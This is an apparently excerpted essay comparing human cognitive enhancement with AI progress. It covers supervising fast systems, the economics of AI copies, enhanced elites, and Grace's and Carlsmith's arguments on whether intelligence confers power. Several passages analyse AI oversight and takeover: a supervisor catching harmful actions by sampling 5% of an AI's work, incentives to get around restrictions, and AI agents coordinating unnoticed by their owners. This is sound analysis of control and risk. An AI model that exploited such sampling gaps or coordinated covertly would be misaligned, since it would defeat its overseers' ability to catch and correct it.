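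### Supervising something faster

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) considers how faster computing would affect human control. The effect depends on speed relative to the people in charge, since nothing would change if everything sped up equally. People can lose control because they can't follow events or work out a response in time. They can also lose it because parts of a system that work well separately behave badly together or fall out of sync.

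Control can disappear suddenly. An empire whose army takes 30 days to reach a province can hold it if rebels there need 40 days to dig in, because the army arrives first. If the rebels learn to dig in within 25 days, the empire loses the province, even though its army is as fast as before.

Sandberg's examples suggest where faster thinking would help, although he sets enhanced people aside. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only about 5 between Islamabad and Delhi. Officials who thought twice as fast could do 10 minutes of thinking in those 5. That could be enough to notice that a warning was false, although they would still have to wait for radar data and for other people to answer the phone.

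Share trading has become far too fast for people to keep up with, even if a drug sped up their reactions. Delays fell from seconds around 2000 to under 10 milliseconds in 2010. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, long enough for 25 trades in a row at that speed. Even someone who reacted twice as fast would be too late for the first 12. Stock exchanges therefore use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading under conditions that people chose in advance. These may not respond to a danger nobody anticipated, so foresight helps their designers more than quick reactions do.

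Competitors who check information carefully can also lose to those who act faster. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. A trading program that stopped to check whether the news was current would have reacted too late. The slowest participant in any joint activity sets the pace, so there is a reason to leave people out when they are the slowest. Enhancement may not change this, because a drone pilot who thinks twice as fast may still be the slowest part of the system.

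A supervisor doesn't always have to keep up with an AI system, because she can check a sample of its work. Suppose she has time to read 5% of the system's actions and recognises every harmful one she reads. If the system takes 20 harmful actions, she has about a 64% chance of catching at least one. Reading twice as fast raises this to 88%. But if there is only one harmful action and it can't be undone, her chance rises only from 5% to 10%. In either case, she loses the gain once the system does twice as much work.

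Sandberg points out that governments can impose speed limits, such as delays on stock exchanges. Faster people would make such limits easier to maintain. If an AI system had to wait for human approval, an enhanced official who needed 5 minutes instead of 10 would halve the wait. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. So even a modest enhancement could help preserve human supervision, provided the rule requires the AI to wait.

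### Copies and numbers

A company that makes a cognitive enhancement drug can expand its use only until everyone takes it. After that, further gains require a better drug. An AI company can keep adding copies of its system for as long as it can get chips and electricity. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that artificial systems are also much easier to edit than brains.

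Suppose a research institute has 1,000 people and runs 1,000 AI agents, each doing as much work as one person. An enhancement that makes the people 20% more productive adds the work of 200 people, while doubling the number of agents adds the work of 1,000. The people's share of the work rises from 50% to about 55% with enhancement, then falls to 37.5% when the agents double. Without enhancement, it would have fallen to 33%.

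Copies of an AI system add less to judgment than to labour. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of an equally accurate AI system all give the same answer, their vote is right only 60% of the time. Real people share some errors and real copies sometimes disagree, so the difference would be smaller. People would also lose some of this advantage if many of them took the same drug and it distorted their judgment in the same way.

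The owners of AI also decide what most of these copies do. So at first, a million agents make the company's owners more powerful, not the agents themselves. Whether the agents later gain power of their own depends partly on whether they pursue the same goals as each other and can coordinate without their owners noticing.

### An enhanced elite

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path than building AI, but he concluded that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He wrote that evolution has left people with a habit of treating competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might therefore be more benign than an enhanced human. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion because they count ordinary human motives as an advantage of enhanced people over AI.

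Present enhancements are too weak to create much of an elite through ability alone. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. If intelligence accounts for the whole difference and each of the 30 points adds the same amount, the 5.7 points that embryo selection might add today would be worth about $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

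Small gains matter more when many people compete for a few places. Suppose an employer hires only people who score in the top 1% on a test. If a small group gains 0.4 SD, 2.7% of its members qualify instead of 1%. If everyone gains 0.4 SD and the employer still hires the top 1%, nobody's chances change, but everyone has to take the treatment to avoid falling behind. In share trading, a one-millisecond advantage has reportedly been worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because the fastest trader takes so much of the profit.

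Who gets an enhancement depends on its form. A cheap pill can spread quickly, and Vinge observed that the losers of a competition now often adopt the winners' methods. Brain surgery costs far more, and embryo selection can't help anyone already born. A study of customer-support workers is more encouraging about inequality, because the least experienced gained the most from AI-suggested replies. But those workers all had access to the same tool, so the study doesn't show what happens when only some people can get one.

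A large, secret gain in one state's general intelligence would be more worrying than a slightly better stimulant. A country that raised the intelligence of even 1% of its people by 3 SD could have far more exceptional scientists than its rivals, though with embryo selection it would have to wait for them to grow up. Vinge doubted that governments could stop advances in automation, because a country that forbade them would only ensure that someone else got them first. Enhancement could set off the same kind of race. For now, access to AI is likely to matter more, since a government can quickly add thousands of AI agents.

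### Does intelligence confer power?

Grace doubts that individual intelligence gives anyone much power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from other people's accumulated knowledge and from money, trade and institutions. Someone twice as intelligent as Bob would get a somewhat larger share of what society already produces, not technology twice as good.

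Grace gives other examples to suggest that greater intelligence doesn't always bring much more power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. AI systems may also lack allies, legal rights and people's trust, and their owners may keep everything the systems earn. Grace also thinks AI agents should be compared with people who have the best AI tools, which makes the gap smaller.

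Carlsmith starts from humanity's control over its environment. He points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, and says that something about human minds seems central to making them possible. He argues that an agent much better than humans at planning, learning and cooperating could be very powerful, and that people should be cautious about building one.

He admits that the comparison with other species is "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but don't control what happens to mice, and a person without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in human evolution. In 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

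The two disagree less than they seem to. Both think people became powerful by sharing knowledge and working in groups, and both recognise that AI systems could do the same. Grace even guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends partly on how much thinking AI does in total. A set of systems only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but one as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

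Grace's evidence is strongest on enhanced individuals. People 30 IQ points above average don't run the world, and that is about as far as any proposed enhancement might take someone in the near future. The evidence is weaker on advanced AI, which may differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Grace replies that human abilities already vary widely. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the distance from random moves to amateur play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. But these are rough guesses about one game, and they are weak evidence about a large, fast and well-organised population of AI systems.

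Rights and capital could protect people even if the gap became enormous. A retired investor doesn't have to outthink the employees of the companies she owns. Mohseni cites a related argument by the writer Matthew Barnett, that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues are less optimistic about ownership, citing the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If people's wealth grew by 5% a year while the economy as a whole grew by 30%, after ten years they would be 63% richer, but their share of total wealth would have fallen by almost nine tenths. They could buy more than before, unless AI companies outbid them for land and energy, but they would have much less influence over what the economy produces.

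Redistribution has a similar weakness. A government could tax AI and pay every citizen, but people would depend on the government to keep paying even after it no longer needed them. So capital and rights are probably better protection than a slightly higher IQ, but people would need to keep enough political power to defend them.

### Who gains in each case

The table assumes a one-time enhancement that makes people 20% more productive. With fast progress, AI's output doubles every four months, so the gain offsets about a month of AI progress. If technical limits or a halt slow progress, output doubles every four years, and the same gain offsets about a year. The table leaves out enhanced researchers' effect on AI progress, which would reduce the benefit most when AI is moving fast. "Evidence" means measurements or experiments support the main claim, and "argument" means it rests on models,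 analogies or reasoning.

| AI progress | Access to enhancement | People against AI | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Widely shared | AI gains. People are slightly closer than they would have been, but the gap in output keeps growing. (Evidence for the trend, argument for any loss of power) | Rankings change little. Weaker performers may gain most. (Evidence, mainly from AI tools) |
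| Fast | Restricted | AI gains. A few enhanced supervisors can check somewhat more of its work. (Argument) | Owners of AI gain most. Enhanced people gain an edge for scarce jobs. (Argument) |
| Slowed | Widely shared | People keep more of their bargaining power for longer, and may have time to secure their rights. (Argument) | Most people become more productive, but advantages in competition largely cancel out. (Argument) |
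| Slowed | Restricted | People as a whole gain if the enhanced few use their abilities for everyone's benefit. (Argument) | Enhanced classes and states gain most, especially if the enhancement is general and others can't copy it. (Argument) |
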